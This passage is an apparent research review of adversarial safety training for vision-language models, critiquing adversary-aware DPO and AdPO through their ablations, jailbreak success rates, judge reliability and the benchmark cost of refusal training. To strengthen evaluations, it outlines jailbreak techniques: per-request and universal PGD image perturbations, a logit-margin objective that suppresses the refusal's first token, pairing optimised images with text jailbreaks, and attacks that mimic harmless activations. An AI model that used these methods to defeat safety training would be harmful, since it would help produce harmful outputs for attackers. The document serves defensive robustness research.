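8. Score both responses on the perturbed images, combine these scores with the stored ones in the adversary-aware loss, and update the final model.
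9. Repeat steps 7 and 8 for the chosen number of epochs.

The reference-only variant keeps stage one but replaces stage two with plain DPO on clean images. The loss-only variant skips steps 2 to 4 and uses the original model as its reference.

Step 6 includes the word "normally" because Weng and colleagues never say which weights the final model starts from. The choice of starting weights affects how to interpret their results, and the ablation below gives some evidence about which they used.

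### What the settings change

All the models train with a learning rate of 2e-5, a batch size of 64 and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. The other settings vary:

| | Stage one | Stage two, full method and reference-only | Plain DPO and loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 5 on the LLaVA models, 3 on Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 | 10 |
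| $\beta$ | not used | 0.01 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.1 on the others | 0.1 |
| $\alpha$ | 30 on LLaVA-1.5, 3 on Qwen2-VL, 0.6 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.4 on InternVL2 | not used | not used |

The stage-one settings are inferred from a column headed "AT" in the paper's list of settings. "AT" is also the name of a baseline in the published version, but the column already appears in the preprint, which doesn't report that baseline, so it probably describes stage one.

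LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + \frac{s}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share an inner dimension $r$, the rank. Weng and colleagues use a rank of 128 and a scaling factor $s$ of 256, so the correction counts double. (They call $s$ "LoRA alpha", which has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in the loss.) For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the correction has about 1 million trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. A higher rank allows more complicated changes and needs more memory.

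LoRA also makes it easy to use the wrong reference by mistake. Training code often computes the reference's log-probabilities by switching the LoRA correction off, which avoids loading a second model. If the developer hasn't first merged the stage-one correction into the weights, this gives the original model instead of the robust reference. The run will still finish without an error.

With 200 harmful pairs and batches of 64, an epoch has about three updates. Plain DPO and the loss-only variant therefore make about 31 updates in total, while stage two of the full method makes about 16 on the LLaVA models and 9 on the others. If an iteration in the reported timings is one update, stage two takes about an hour on LLaVA-1.5. With so few updates, how far the weights can move depends largely on the learning rate. Halving the batch size would double the number of updates but make each one noisier.

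Training computes new perturbations in each epoch, so more epochs also mean more attacks. The loss-only variant uses ten different perturbations of each image. Across both stages, the full method uses seven for the LLaVA models and five for the others.

Liu and colleagues train AdPO for two epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 1e-5. If they used the standard version of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, that would mean about 20,000 updates. When they updated all the weights of their small model instead of only the image encoder, scores fell slightly, from 73.6 to 72.3 on clean images and from 52.3 to 50.4 on perturbed ones. They attribute the drop to the encoder transferring less well to the larger model.

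### Choosing alpha

If $\alpha$ is too small, the model can minimise the stage-one loss by refusing almost everything, and if it is too large, the ordinary examples outweigh the refusals. Weng and colleagues trained with several values of $\alpha$ and plotted each model's attack success rate and false harm rate, which is the share of harmless MM-Vet questions wrongly flagged as harmful. They chose $\alpha$ near the point where the two curves cross.

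That crossing point is less meaningful than it looks, because each curve has its own vertical axis. Suppose that, as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 40, attack success rises linearly from 2% to 6% and false harm falls linearly from 4% to 0%. On a shared axis, the lines cross at $\alpha = 10$, where both rates are 3%. If each line is stretched to fill the height of the plot, they cross at $\alpha = 20$, where attack success is 4% and false harm is 2%. Choosing $\alpha$ at the crossing therefore makes the trade-off depend partly on how the axes are scaled. Even on a shared axis, the crossing would be the right choice only for a developer who wanted the two rates to be equal.

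A better approach would be to set a limit on false refusals beforehand, then choose the $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success rate within that limit. The questions used to choose $\alpha$ should not appear in the final test. Weng and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using MM-Vet and also report MM-Vet scores as results, so those scores may be slightly inflated.

The chosen values of $\alpha$ differ by a factor of 75 between LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, and by a factor of 50 between the two LLaVA models, but Weng and colleagues don't explain why. The code may treat response length differently for different models. For a 100-token answer, a loss that sums the tokens' log-probabilities is 100 times larger than one that averages them, so the same $\alpha$ would have a very different effect. The searches also covered different ranges, up to about 1 for LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2 but beyond 40 for LLaVA-1.5.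 A developer with a new model should search over several orders of magnitude instead of copying a published value.

### What each half contributes

The table gives the success rate of the per-request image attack, with 200 requests per model.

| Model | Plain DPO | Reference-only | Loss-only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0% | 1.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.0% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
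| Qwen2-VL | 6.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| InternVL2 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

(The paper also gives 0.5% for the full method on LLaVA-1.6 in another table.)

On LLaVA-1.5, nearly all the improvement comes from the robust reference, which leaves two successful attacks out of 200. Adding the adversarial loss removes one of them. On LLaVA-1.6, the reference-only variant is no better than plain DPO (17 successful attacks against DPO's 14, a difference that could easily be chance), and the adversarial loss seems to be the useful half. If a developer tested only one of these models, the choice of model would determine which half of the method they dropped.

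The results on InternVL2 are the best evidence for keeping both parts of the method. The full method allows 18 successful attacks, compared with 38 for the loss-only variant and 44 for the reference-only variant. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of the 200 requests, but each method was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The full method's advantage over the loss-only variant doesn't come from extra adversarial training, since it attacks each pair about half as many times.

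On LLaVA-1.6, text jailbreak prompts succeed 27.1% of the time after plain DPO, 21.3% after loss-only training and 2.4% after reference-only training. In the preprint, Weng and colleagues suggest that because the loss-only variant perturbs only images, a single stage of alignment may not carry over to text. But reference-only training, which is stage one, also perturbs only images. A more likely explanation is that stage one directly raises the probability of the refusal, whereas a preference loss only has to raise it relative to that of the harmful answer. This would make refusals more common in general, even without an image attack.

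The full method does worse than the reference-only variant on those prompts, at 8.4%, so stage two may undo some of the effect. On LLaVA-1.5 the full method does better, at 0.2% compared with 2.4% for reference-only.

### Starting point or anchor

If the final model starts as a copy of the robust reference, it is already robust before stage two begins. Keeping it close to the reference during that stage may then contribute little, although the usual explanation for using a robust reference is that it gives the final model better behaviour to stay close to.

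The reference-only variant helps to separate these explanations, because its second stage contains no attacks. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - c\big]\Big)$$

with $c$ the reference model's lead for the refusal on the clean image. If the final model started from the original weights, everything it learned from the robust reference would have to come through $c$, a single number for each of the 200 pairs. Those numbers would say nothing about how to process a perturbed image.

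They could still have some effect. Suppose the refusal leads by 16 in the original model and by 60 in the robust reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, a final model starting from the original weights would begin with a margin of −4.4 and a loss of 4.41, and training would push it hard towards refusing. Stronger refusals on clean images might give some protection under attack, but it's hard to believe that they would take LLaVA-1.5 from 33.0% to 1.0% in half as many epochs as plain DPO.

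So the final model probably starts from the robust reference. Starting the model from its reference is also ordinary practice in DPO, and Liu and colleagues likewise define the reference as identical to the original state of the model in training. The preprint also describes the loss-only variant as "single-stage", which suggests that the other variants put the same model through two stages. None of this is proof, and anyone reproducing the method should check the code. An easy test is to look at the reference-only variant's loss at the start of training, which should be 0.69 if the final model is a copy of its reference, and normally higher if it starts from the original weights.

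Weng and colleagues could have settled how much the reference model matters by testing the stage-one model on its own. If it already resists the attack about as well as the full method, preference training adds little to safety. The plots used to choose $\alpha$ are weak evidence of this. The attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 stays below 10% throughout, but the paper doesn't say whether the plots show the stage-one model or the final one. It would also help to train one model from the robust weights with the original model as the reference, and another the other way round.

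The ablation also lacks a variant whose reference model is trained on refusals without attacks. The loss-only variant and plain DPO use a reference with no fine-tuning, so comparing them with the full method can't separate the effect of learning refusals from the effect of learning them under attack. Xhonneux and colleagues note that the original DPO paper recommends supervised training on the preferred responses before DPO, so that the reference gives them sensible probabilities. Stage one follows that advice but adds attacks to the training. With supervised tuning alone, 76.0% of per-request attacks succeeded against LLaVA-1.5, so refusal training without attacks is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but no one has tested it as a first stage before DPO.

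Which explanation is right affects where to spend computation, even for a developer who only cares that the final model resists attacks. If the starting point provides most of the benefit, more varied data and stronger attacks in stage one should help more than tuning $\beta$ in stage two.

### Training on a bare difference in log-probability

Direct adversarial training, the baseline without a reference or a logistic function, minimises

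$$\mathcal{L} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x') - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')$$

Weng and colleagues blame its instability on the second term, which they say dominates the loss and pushes the model towards giving every output a low probability.

The claim about the second term doesn't follow from the formula. A probability can't exceed one, so $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')$ can't go below zero. It equals zero when the model always gives the refusal, and it rises as the refusal becomes less likely. The first term has no lower limit and keeps falling as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so the model can always reduce the loss further.

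The gradients lead to the same conclusion. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This shrinks towards zero as training raises $p$, but approaches one as training lowers it. Once the model has learned to refuse, the refusal's term therefore contributes almost nothing, while the rejected response's term still pushes its tokens' logits down at nearly full strength.

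Weng and colleagues could still be right about the outcome, because the two responses differ in length. Suppose the refusal has 8 tokens and the harmful answer has 200. A model that chose every token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would give each one a log-probability of about −10.4. The refusal's total would be −83 and the harmful answer's −2,075, for a loss of about −1,992. This model would write gibberish, but its loss would be far below that of a model that always refuses and gives the harmful answer a log-probability of −100. The random model has this advantage only if the code sums log-probabilities over tokens, since averaging them would give it a loss of zero.

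However, the reported scores don't show a collapse. In LLaVABench, GPT-4 compares the model's open-ended answers to 60 questions with reference answers, so damaged text should lower the score.

| Model | Attack success, plain DPO | Attack success, direct adversarial training | LLaVABench, original model | LLaVABench, plain DPO | LLaVABench, direct adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0% | 17.5% | 59.5 | 54.4 | 58.6 |
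| Qwen2-VL | 6.0% | 9.5% | 88.0 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| InternVL2 | 33.5% | 34.5% | 73.3 | 73.9 | 69.6 |

Direct adversarial training keeps LLaVA-1.5 closer to its original score than plain DPO does, but it beats plain DPO on safety only on that model. On all three models, attacks with composed images succeed more often after direct adversarial training than after plain DPO (24.1% against 8.8% on LLaVA-1.5).

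This pattern looks more like too little safety training than a runaway loss. If the "AT" column in the settings also applies to this baseline, it trained for two epochs and the loss-only variant for ten. Its loss may also have included a term for ordinary examples, with a weight of 30 on LLaVA-1.5, though the formula Weng and colleagues print omits it. The instability could have appeared in runs they didn't report. The comparison can't show that a preference loss is better than a bare difference, because the amount of training probably changed too.

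The value of $\beta$ is another reason for doubt. The full method uses 0.01 on LLaVA-1.5, which makes the DPO loss nearly linear over the range that matters. Widening the refusal's log-probability lead by 50 beyond the reference's reduces the gradient's weight only from 0.50 to 0.38. In that range, the full method changes the two responses' probabilities almost as the bare difference does, and the reference does little to restrain it. The full method's much better result, 0.5% against 17.5%, must then be due in good part to something else, most likely stage one.

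Xhonneux and colleagues, whose work the baseline extends, add a cut-off to each term of the difference, past which the term's slope falls to a thousandth of its normal value. They also mix in ordinary conversations. Weng and colleagues mention no cut-offs, so their baseline may be weaker than the method it represents.

Bounding the rejected response's term from below isn't enough by itself. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried replacing $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')$ with $-\log(1 - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x'))$, which can't go below zero, and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. One possible reason is that this version has almost no effect on responses that are already unlikely. If it uses the probability of the whole response, a log-probability of −20 reduces the gradient's weight to about two in a billion. A cut-off, or DPO's logistic function, keeps penalising the rejected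 response until the model reaches a chosen level.

### Other preference losses

The two-stage procedure doesn't depend on DPO's loss. The IPO version cut the per-request attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 9.5% to 0.5% and the success rate of composed images from 8.5% to 2.2%.

On this model, composed images succeeded 23.5% of the time after plain DPO and much less often after plain IPO. After adversarial training, the success rates for the two losses are practically equal, at 2.2% and 2.1%. There is no ablation for IPO, so it isn't known whether the gain comes from the reference or the loss. CAPO, the text-only method of Xhonneux and colleagues, shows that an IPO loss can work with the original model as its reference.

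Doing without a reference model altogether is harder, at least in AdPO. SimPO did worse there than IPO, KTO and StepDPO, which Liu and colleagues suggest was "possibly due to the removal of the reference model". But SimPO also averages log-probabilities over response length and requires a minimum gap between the two responses' scores, and Liu and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

AdPO may need its reference more than refusal training does. Its preferred and rejected descriptions are for different images, and the reference corrects for how likely each description initially was given its own image, a correction SimPO lacks. In adversary-aware DPO, both responses are paired with the same perturbed image, so SimPO's result is weak evidence about whether refusal training could work without a reference.

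## Testing the trained model against white-box attacks

An attack success rate near zero may mean that the model has no weakness within the perturbation budget, or that the attack failed to find one. Both papers report low jailbreak rates after training, but how well those rates measure robustness depends on how strong the test attacks were.

### One image per request, or one for all

Weng and colleagues run two white-box attacks on each model. Both use 200 requests from HarmBench, and the HarmBench classifier marks the answers. Write $f_i(\delta)$ for the log-probability of a harmful answer to request $i$ when the image carries the perturbation $\delta$. In outline, the per-request attack solves a separate problem for every request, while the universal attack looks for one perturbation that works on all of them:

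$$\text{per request:}\;\; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} f_i(\delta_i) \qquad\qquad \text{universal:}\;\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_i f_i(\delta)$$

The paper gives neither the budget nor the number of steps for either attack, so readers can't tell whether the test attacks were stronger than the ones used in training.

These are the success rates of the per-request attack:

| Model | Original | Plain DPO | Adversary-aware DPO | 95% interval for adversary-aware DPO |
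|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.0% | 33.0% | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 30.0% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 0.5–4.3% |
| InternVL2 | 65.5% | 33.5% | 9.0% | 5.8–13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |

The Wilson intervals account only for chance in which 200 requests were tested, not for differences between training runs or for a better attack. Even so, the drop in successful attacks from plain DPO is too large to be chance on LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2.5-VL. The evidence is weaker on Qwen2-VL, where successes fell from 12 to 3. InternVL2 is still fairly easy to attack, with 18 of 200 requests succeeding.

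After adversary-aware DPO, the universal image fails on all 200 requests on every model except LLaVA-1.5, where it succeeds on 10. That is odd, because the per-request attack succeeds on only one request on the same model. With the same starting image and the same budget, a per-request attacker could always use the universal image, so

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i f_i(\delta) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} f_i(\delta_i)$$

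and a thorough per-request search should do at least as well. Either the universal attack had a larger budget or a better starting image, or the per-request attack missed at least nine images that would have worked. In both cases, 0.5% is too low as an estimate of how often a white-box attacker can jailbreak this model. Counting a request as vulnerable if either attack succeeds gives at least 5.0%, with an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The same thing happens on Qwen2.5-VL after plain DPO, where the universal image succeeds on 24 requests and the per-request attack on 15.

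Adversary-aware DPO also does well against black-box attacks. After this training, jailbreak prompts drawn in an image never succeed on any of the five models. Text jailbreaks succeed 8.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and almost never on the others. Composed images succeed between 0.0% and 4.7% of the time, compared with between 50% and 58% before safety training. The adversarial part contributes more to this improvement on some models than on others. On InternVL2, plain DPO lowers the success rate of composed images from 50.2% to 16.2%, and adversary-aware DPO lowers it to 4.7%. On Qwen2-VL, the rate is 5.1% with plain DPO and 4.0% with adversary-aware DPO.

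### The comparison with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2

Weng and colleagues also run the three black-box tests on closed models, where attacks succeed on average 8.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 4.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49.4% against Gemini 2 Pro. For the four adversarially trained open models in the comparison, the averages range from 0.07% to 2.9%. The researchers present this as evidence that the method is effective against black-box attacks.

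However, ordinary safety tuning alone produces much the same ranking. The published figures for plain DPO average 6.4% for LLaVA-1.5, which beats GPT-4o, and 1.7% for Qwen2-VL, which beats all three closed models. All of the fine-tuned models had trained on harmful requests drawn as text or illustrated with Stable Diffusion, and two of the three tests contain similar requests. A model that refuses too readily also does well on a test made up only of harmful requests.

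LLaVA-1.5 with plain DPO also shows that black-box results are weak evidence of white-box robustness. It beats GPT-4o on the black-box average, but an image optimised against its own weights succeeds against it one time in three. Only the companies that own the closed models can run that attack on them, because the weights are private, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would do better or worse than LLaVA-1.5 under the same attack.

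The closed models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, have also since been replaced, so the comparison can't be used to rank current systems, even on black-box attacks.

### AdPO's test on 40 requests

Although AdPO's training data contains no harmful requests, Liu and colleagues include a small jailbreak test in their appendix. They put different image encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and count how many of 40 attacks succeed. TeCoA, TGA-ZSR and FARE are earlier encoders that other researchers adversarially trained.

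| Encoder | Successes, clean image | Successes, perturbed image | 95% interval, perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 14 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 47–76% |
| TeCoA | 14 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 26–55% |
| TGA-ZSR | 15 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 26–55% |
| FARE | 13 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 26–55% |
| AdPO | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 10–35% |

(The paper prints the budget as 16/266, presumably a misprint for 16/255.)

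AdPO clearly beats the original encoder under attack, but its lead over the three earlier robust encoders is less certain. Even if AdPO and an earlier encoder were equally safe, a gap as large as 8 versus 16 would appear roughly 9% of the time.

Perturbing the image adds 11 successes to the clean-image count with the original encoder, between one and three with the earlier robust encoders, and none with AdPO. The earlier robust encoders had therefore already removed most of the perturbation's effect. AdPO's advantage over them comes mainly from having fewer successes on clean images, and nothing in its training explains why a model using it should refuse more requests when the image is clean. The drop from 14 to 8 could be due to chance, since a gap of that size would arise about one time in five between equally safe models.

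AdPO's resistance to the jailbreak attack at this budget is also puzzling. At 16/255, eight times the training budget, an ordinary untargeted attack cuts the model's CIDEr score, a measure of caption quality, from 115.3 to 20.2 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The attacker can clearly still strongly influence what the encoder passes to the language model, yet the jailbreak attack gains nothing from this. Producing a harmful answer may need finer control than spoiling a caption does. The jailbreak attack may also have been weak. The paper says only that the set-up follows earlier work, without giving the number of steps or stating whether the researchers computed a new image against each encoder. If they reused an image made for the original encoder, the test measured transfer rather than white-box robustness.

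Liu and colleagues note that jailbreaking is a very active area of research and caution that their evaluation "may somewhat overestimate" performance.

### Why low rates often don't last

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They chose and tuned an attack for each defence, which is known as adaptive evaluation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero, but they had relied on fixed lists of known attacks or on general-purpose optimisers with little computing power.

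*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences, published at leading machine learning venues, that adaptive attacks later bypassed. A stronger attack can be similar to the one first used to evaluate the defence. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), two researchers made three changes to the attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers, a defence for text models, and then broke both released versions on every attempt. That attack perturbed embeddings, so it searched a continuous space, as an image attack does.

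Adversary-aware DPO computes attacks inside the training loop, which gives it an advantage over many of the broken defences. Nasr and colleagues say this approach has given meaningful robustness in image classification, whereas training on attacks prepared in advance fails against new ones. But they add that the robustness holds for the kind of attack used in the loop, and their experiments didn't include a vision-language model trained this way.

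Weng and colleagues test their model under conditions close to those used in training. Training and testing both draw on HarmBench, and the paper doesn't say whether any requests appear in both. The training attack and the test attacks all use gradients to make harmful answers more likely. The paper reports no attack designed with knowledge of the defence, such as one that targets its fixed refusal.

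By contrast, *SPARK* (2026), which proposes a different defence for vision-language models, tests it with adaptive attacks on 200 requests kept separate from the training data. One attack tunes a text suffix on 50 requests and tests it on 150 others. The paper also reports how often an attack switches off the defence's safety mechanism, which helps show whether a failed attack failed at that stage or later.

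No one seems to have published an independent replication of adversary-aware DPO. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that outside checks will be rare for language models, because running them takes a lot of compute and attacks on text are inefficient. These obstacles are smaller for image attacks. Based on the earlier timing estimates for LLaVA-1.5, running 1,000 attack steps on each of the 200 requests would take about 13 hours on the two GPUs that Weng and colleagues used. Ten restarts would take about 260 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the 2,400 or more that their whole project needed.

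### More steps, more restarts, larger budgets

A stronger evaluation can start by running the same per-request attack for longer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few iterations and unsuitable step sizes among the common reasons defences look better than they are. The simplest safeguard is to plot the attack's success rate against the number of steps and keep running the attack until the curve has been flat for some time.

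PGD can get stuck, so the evaluator should restart it from several starting points. An attacker needs only one success, so a request should count as broken if any restart succeeds. If each restart has a 5% chance of breaking a particular request, ten independent restarts have about a 40% chance. One of the starting points should be the universal image, which would also settle the discrepancy on LLaVA-1.5.

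Liu and colleagues follow some of this advice when they test image understanding. Their test attack runs for 100 steps, ten times as many as in training, and uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. As they raise the perturbation budget, AdPO's CIDEr score on COCO falls from 68.9 at 2/255 to 47.6 at 4/255, 42.5 at 8/255 and 20.2 at 16/255. Scores at several budgets are more useful than a single score because they show how quickly protection fades beyond the training budget.

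For refusal training, the curve should extend to an unlimited budget, because an attacker working in private doesn't need to hide the noise.

### Attacks that fit the new refusals

The choice of target can matter more than the number of steps. Liu and colleagues ran a targeted attack for 10,000 iterations at 4/255, trying to make the model output one of five fixed sentences, such as a false earthquake warning. The attack failed on all 100 attempts against AdPO and succeeded on all 100 against the original encoder. Yet AdPO is vulnerable to targets close to the truth, as described earlier, so this result alone would have made the model seem almost immune when it was not.

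The equivalent weak spot in adversary-aware DPO may be its fixed refusal wording. An attacker who knows the wording can try to make it less likely without specifying how the model should comply. Weng and colleagues cite an attack that suppresses refusals in text models, but they don't test an image version.

The obvious objective, lowering the log-probability of the refusal's first token, works badly on a confident model. As in training, the gradient with respect to the token's logit shrinks as its probability rises. At a probability of 0.99999 it is only 0.00001, and in low-precision arithmetic such small gradients can round to zero on their way back to the pixels. The attack then stalls even if a damaging image exists. A difference between logits avoids the problem:

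$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \Big[\max_{v \neq s} z_v(\delta) - z_s(\delta)\Big]$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ at the start of the response, and $s$ is the refusal's first token. The slope of this objective doesn't shrink as the model grows more confident. Using this objective alone may only produce a differently worded refusal, so the evaluator should combine it with harmful targets that have varied openings, ideally taken from the undefended model's replies to the same request.

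Models trained on reasoned refusals have no single refusal sentence for an attacker to suppress. They resist the existing per-request attack about as well as the other models (on InternVL2 it succeeds 7.0% of the time, compared with 9.0% after training on the fixed refusal). An adaptive attack would first have to collect a sample of the model's own refusals, then lower the probability of all of them together.

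### Attacking image and text together

Weng and colleagues test optimised images with plain requests, and jailbreak prompts with unoptimised images. They don't test optimised images with jailbreak prompts, though a real attacker could combine them. LLaVA-1.6 would be a good model to test the combination on first, because some text jailbreaks still work on it after adversary-aware DPO. Some prompts that fail by themselves may leave the model close to complying, and adding an optimised image might then make it comply.

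*E$^2$AT* (2025) already uses this combination in training, perturbing the image by up to 8/255 with PGD and attaching a text suffix found by 20 rounds of a gradient-guided token search. An evaluation can use more computation because it attacks the finished model only once. A practical approach is to take the jailbreak prompts that come closest to succeeding, optimise an image for each, and then adjust each prompt again with its new image in place.

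### Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. PGD then fails, but an attack that doesn't depend on those gradients may succeed. Adversarial training can cause this unintentionally, as in the earlier example of a model that learns to defeat one-step attacks.

A standard check in image classification is to remove the attack's budget, the limit on how much it can change each pixel. The attacker can then replace a picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read voting ballots, reports a failed check on one network, which kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255. The paper attributes this to gradient masking when the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss.

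The check needs changing for safety training because a vision-language model can refuse a harmful typed request without using the image. An image attack may then fail even with unlimited perturbation and reliable gradients. A harmless request is a better control. The evaluator asks the trained model to describe a photograph, then optimises the image, with no limit on the perturbation, to produce a particular wrong description. Nothing in the text calls for a refusal, so if PGD still can't control the output, the gradients are probably at fault.

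The evaluator can also optimise images against the original model and the plain DPO model, then try them on the adversarially trained one. If these transferred images succeed more often than images optimised directly against the adversarially trained model, its gradients are misleading the direct attack. A search that uses only output probabilities, without gradients, can check for the same problem but takes more computation.

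After adversary-aware DPO, black-box attacks with composed images succeed on Qwen2-VL 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the per-request white-box attack. When a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, masking may be the cause. This result is only weak evidence of masking, because the two tests use different requests and put the harmful content in different places. The universal image's 10 successes on LLaVA-1.5 are a better reason to investigate, because both attacks used HarmBench requests.

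### Deciding what counts as a success

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. For vision-language models, the allowed attacks are still fairly easy to define, since a pixel budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. Evaluating the output is difficult because someone has to decide whether the text is harmful.

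The HarmBench classifier that Weng and colleagues used is a reasonable choice. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic evaluators on two sets of human-labelled answers and finds that HarmBench's does well, though JADES does best overall. It also notes that the six define a successful jailbreak differently, so success rates from different evaluators aren't directly comparable.

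Small judging errors matter when attack success rates are near zero. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would count about two successes in 200 for a perfectly safe model, as many as Qwen2.5-VL has after adversary-aware DPO. A judge could also miss harmful answers that differ from those it was built to recognise, such as a refusal followed by partial instructions. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges can be manipulated by adversaries, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. With 200 requests, people can read every answer, including those the judge marked as safe.

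### What the hidden-state plots can show

Weng and colleagues also look for evidence of how the training works. They use principal component analysis to plot the last hidden state of LLaVA-1.5's language model, a vector that summarises the whole input. The plots show clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests as reference groups, along with HarmBench requests before and after each white-box attack.

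In the original model, the attacks move HarmBench requests towards the harmless group. The attacked requests stay nearer to the harmful group after adversary-aware DPO, or either of its two parts alone, but not after supervised tuning. The researchers conclude that the trained model is better at recognising harm even under attack.

The plots fit that account, but they add less evidence beyond the success rates than they seem to. The model computes the logits for its next token by rescaling the last hidden state and multiplying it by a matrix. If the model is about to write "Sorry" in reply to nearly every HarmBench request, attacked or not, all of those states must point in directions that favour "Sorry", so they're likely to be near each other. The supervised model, which still complies with 76.0% of per-request attacks, shows no such shift. The plots may therefore largely show which models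 refuse. They also cover only one model, and two groups that look close in a two-dimensional plot can be far apart in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

The plots could also have another explanation. In adversary-aware DPO, every harmful training request comes with a perturbed image and every ordinary one with a clean image, so the model could partly learn to refuse whenever it detects this kind of noise. It must learn more than that, because it also refuses requests with black-box images that contain no optimised noise. But an attacker might get past a noise detector by using a perturbation with a different texture. Adding harmless requests with perturbed images to the plots would help to separate the two explanations. If those requests also moved towards the harmful group, the model would be reacting to the noise.

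An intervention would be stronger evidence than any plot. A researcher could take attacked requests that the trained model refuses, shift their hidden states in a middle layer back towards the harmless group, and check whether the harmful answers return. An attacker can attempt the same shift through the pixels. *Revisiting JBShield* describes attacks on text models that optimise for both a harmful answer and activations that look harmless. These attacks bypassed the leading defences based on internal representations. If adversary-aware DPO works by keeping attacked requests in the harmful region, an image attack that also optimises for harmless-looking activations should succeed more often than the two attacks that Weng and colleagues tried.

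## Measuring what robustness costs in ordinary use

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is only an improvement if the model still handles ordinary requests well. Adversarial training can make a model refuse harmless requests or interpret clean images less accurately. False refusals are the main worry with adversary-aware DPO, which trains a model to refuse, while image accuracy is the main worry with AdPO, which retrains the image encoder. Most benchmark scores don't separate the two problems, because a refused question and a misread image both lower the score.

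### Why theory expects a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that robustness may reduce accuracy. It uses a simple classification problem where the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. One feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 95%. The other $d$ features are noisy numbers, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Any one of these is nearly useless for predicting the label, but their average has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, that probability is 99.9%.

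Now let an attacker move every feature by 0.06, which is $2\eta$. The mean of each weak feature changes from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. Only the first feature survives the attack, so a robust classifier has to settle for about 95%. More generally, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this problem satisfies

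$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the training method TRADES, splits the error under attack into two parts: the error on clean inputs, and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary. TRADES trains on a weighted sum of a clean loss and a penalty for changing the output when the input is perturbed. In the paper's example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness, two classes alternate in strips as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier with no clean errors fails on every attacked input, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time, even under attack.

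Both examples assume that an attacker can erase or reverse the useful evidence without exceeding the budget. That is doubtful for photographs, because changing each colour value by 2/255 rarely alters what a person sees. The theorems therefore show that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is here. Nor do they imply that a robust model must refuse harmless questions, since a harmless question about a photograph stays harmless however the pixels change. False refusals more likely come from the training data, the wording of the preferred responses and how the optimisation went.

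### What adversary-aware DPO loses

Weng and colleagues tested their models on four ordinary benchmarks. LLaVABench and MM-Vet ask open-ended questions about images, and GPT-4 marks the answers. OCRBench has 1,000 questions about text in images, and MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions. Higher scores are better on all four. These are three of their clearest results:

| | Original | Plain DPO | Full method, fixed refusal | Full method, reasoned responses | Share of the full method's loss that plain DPO already causes |
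|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVABench, LLaVA-1.5 | 59.5 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 57.7 | 45% |
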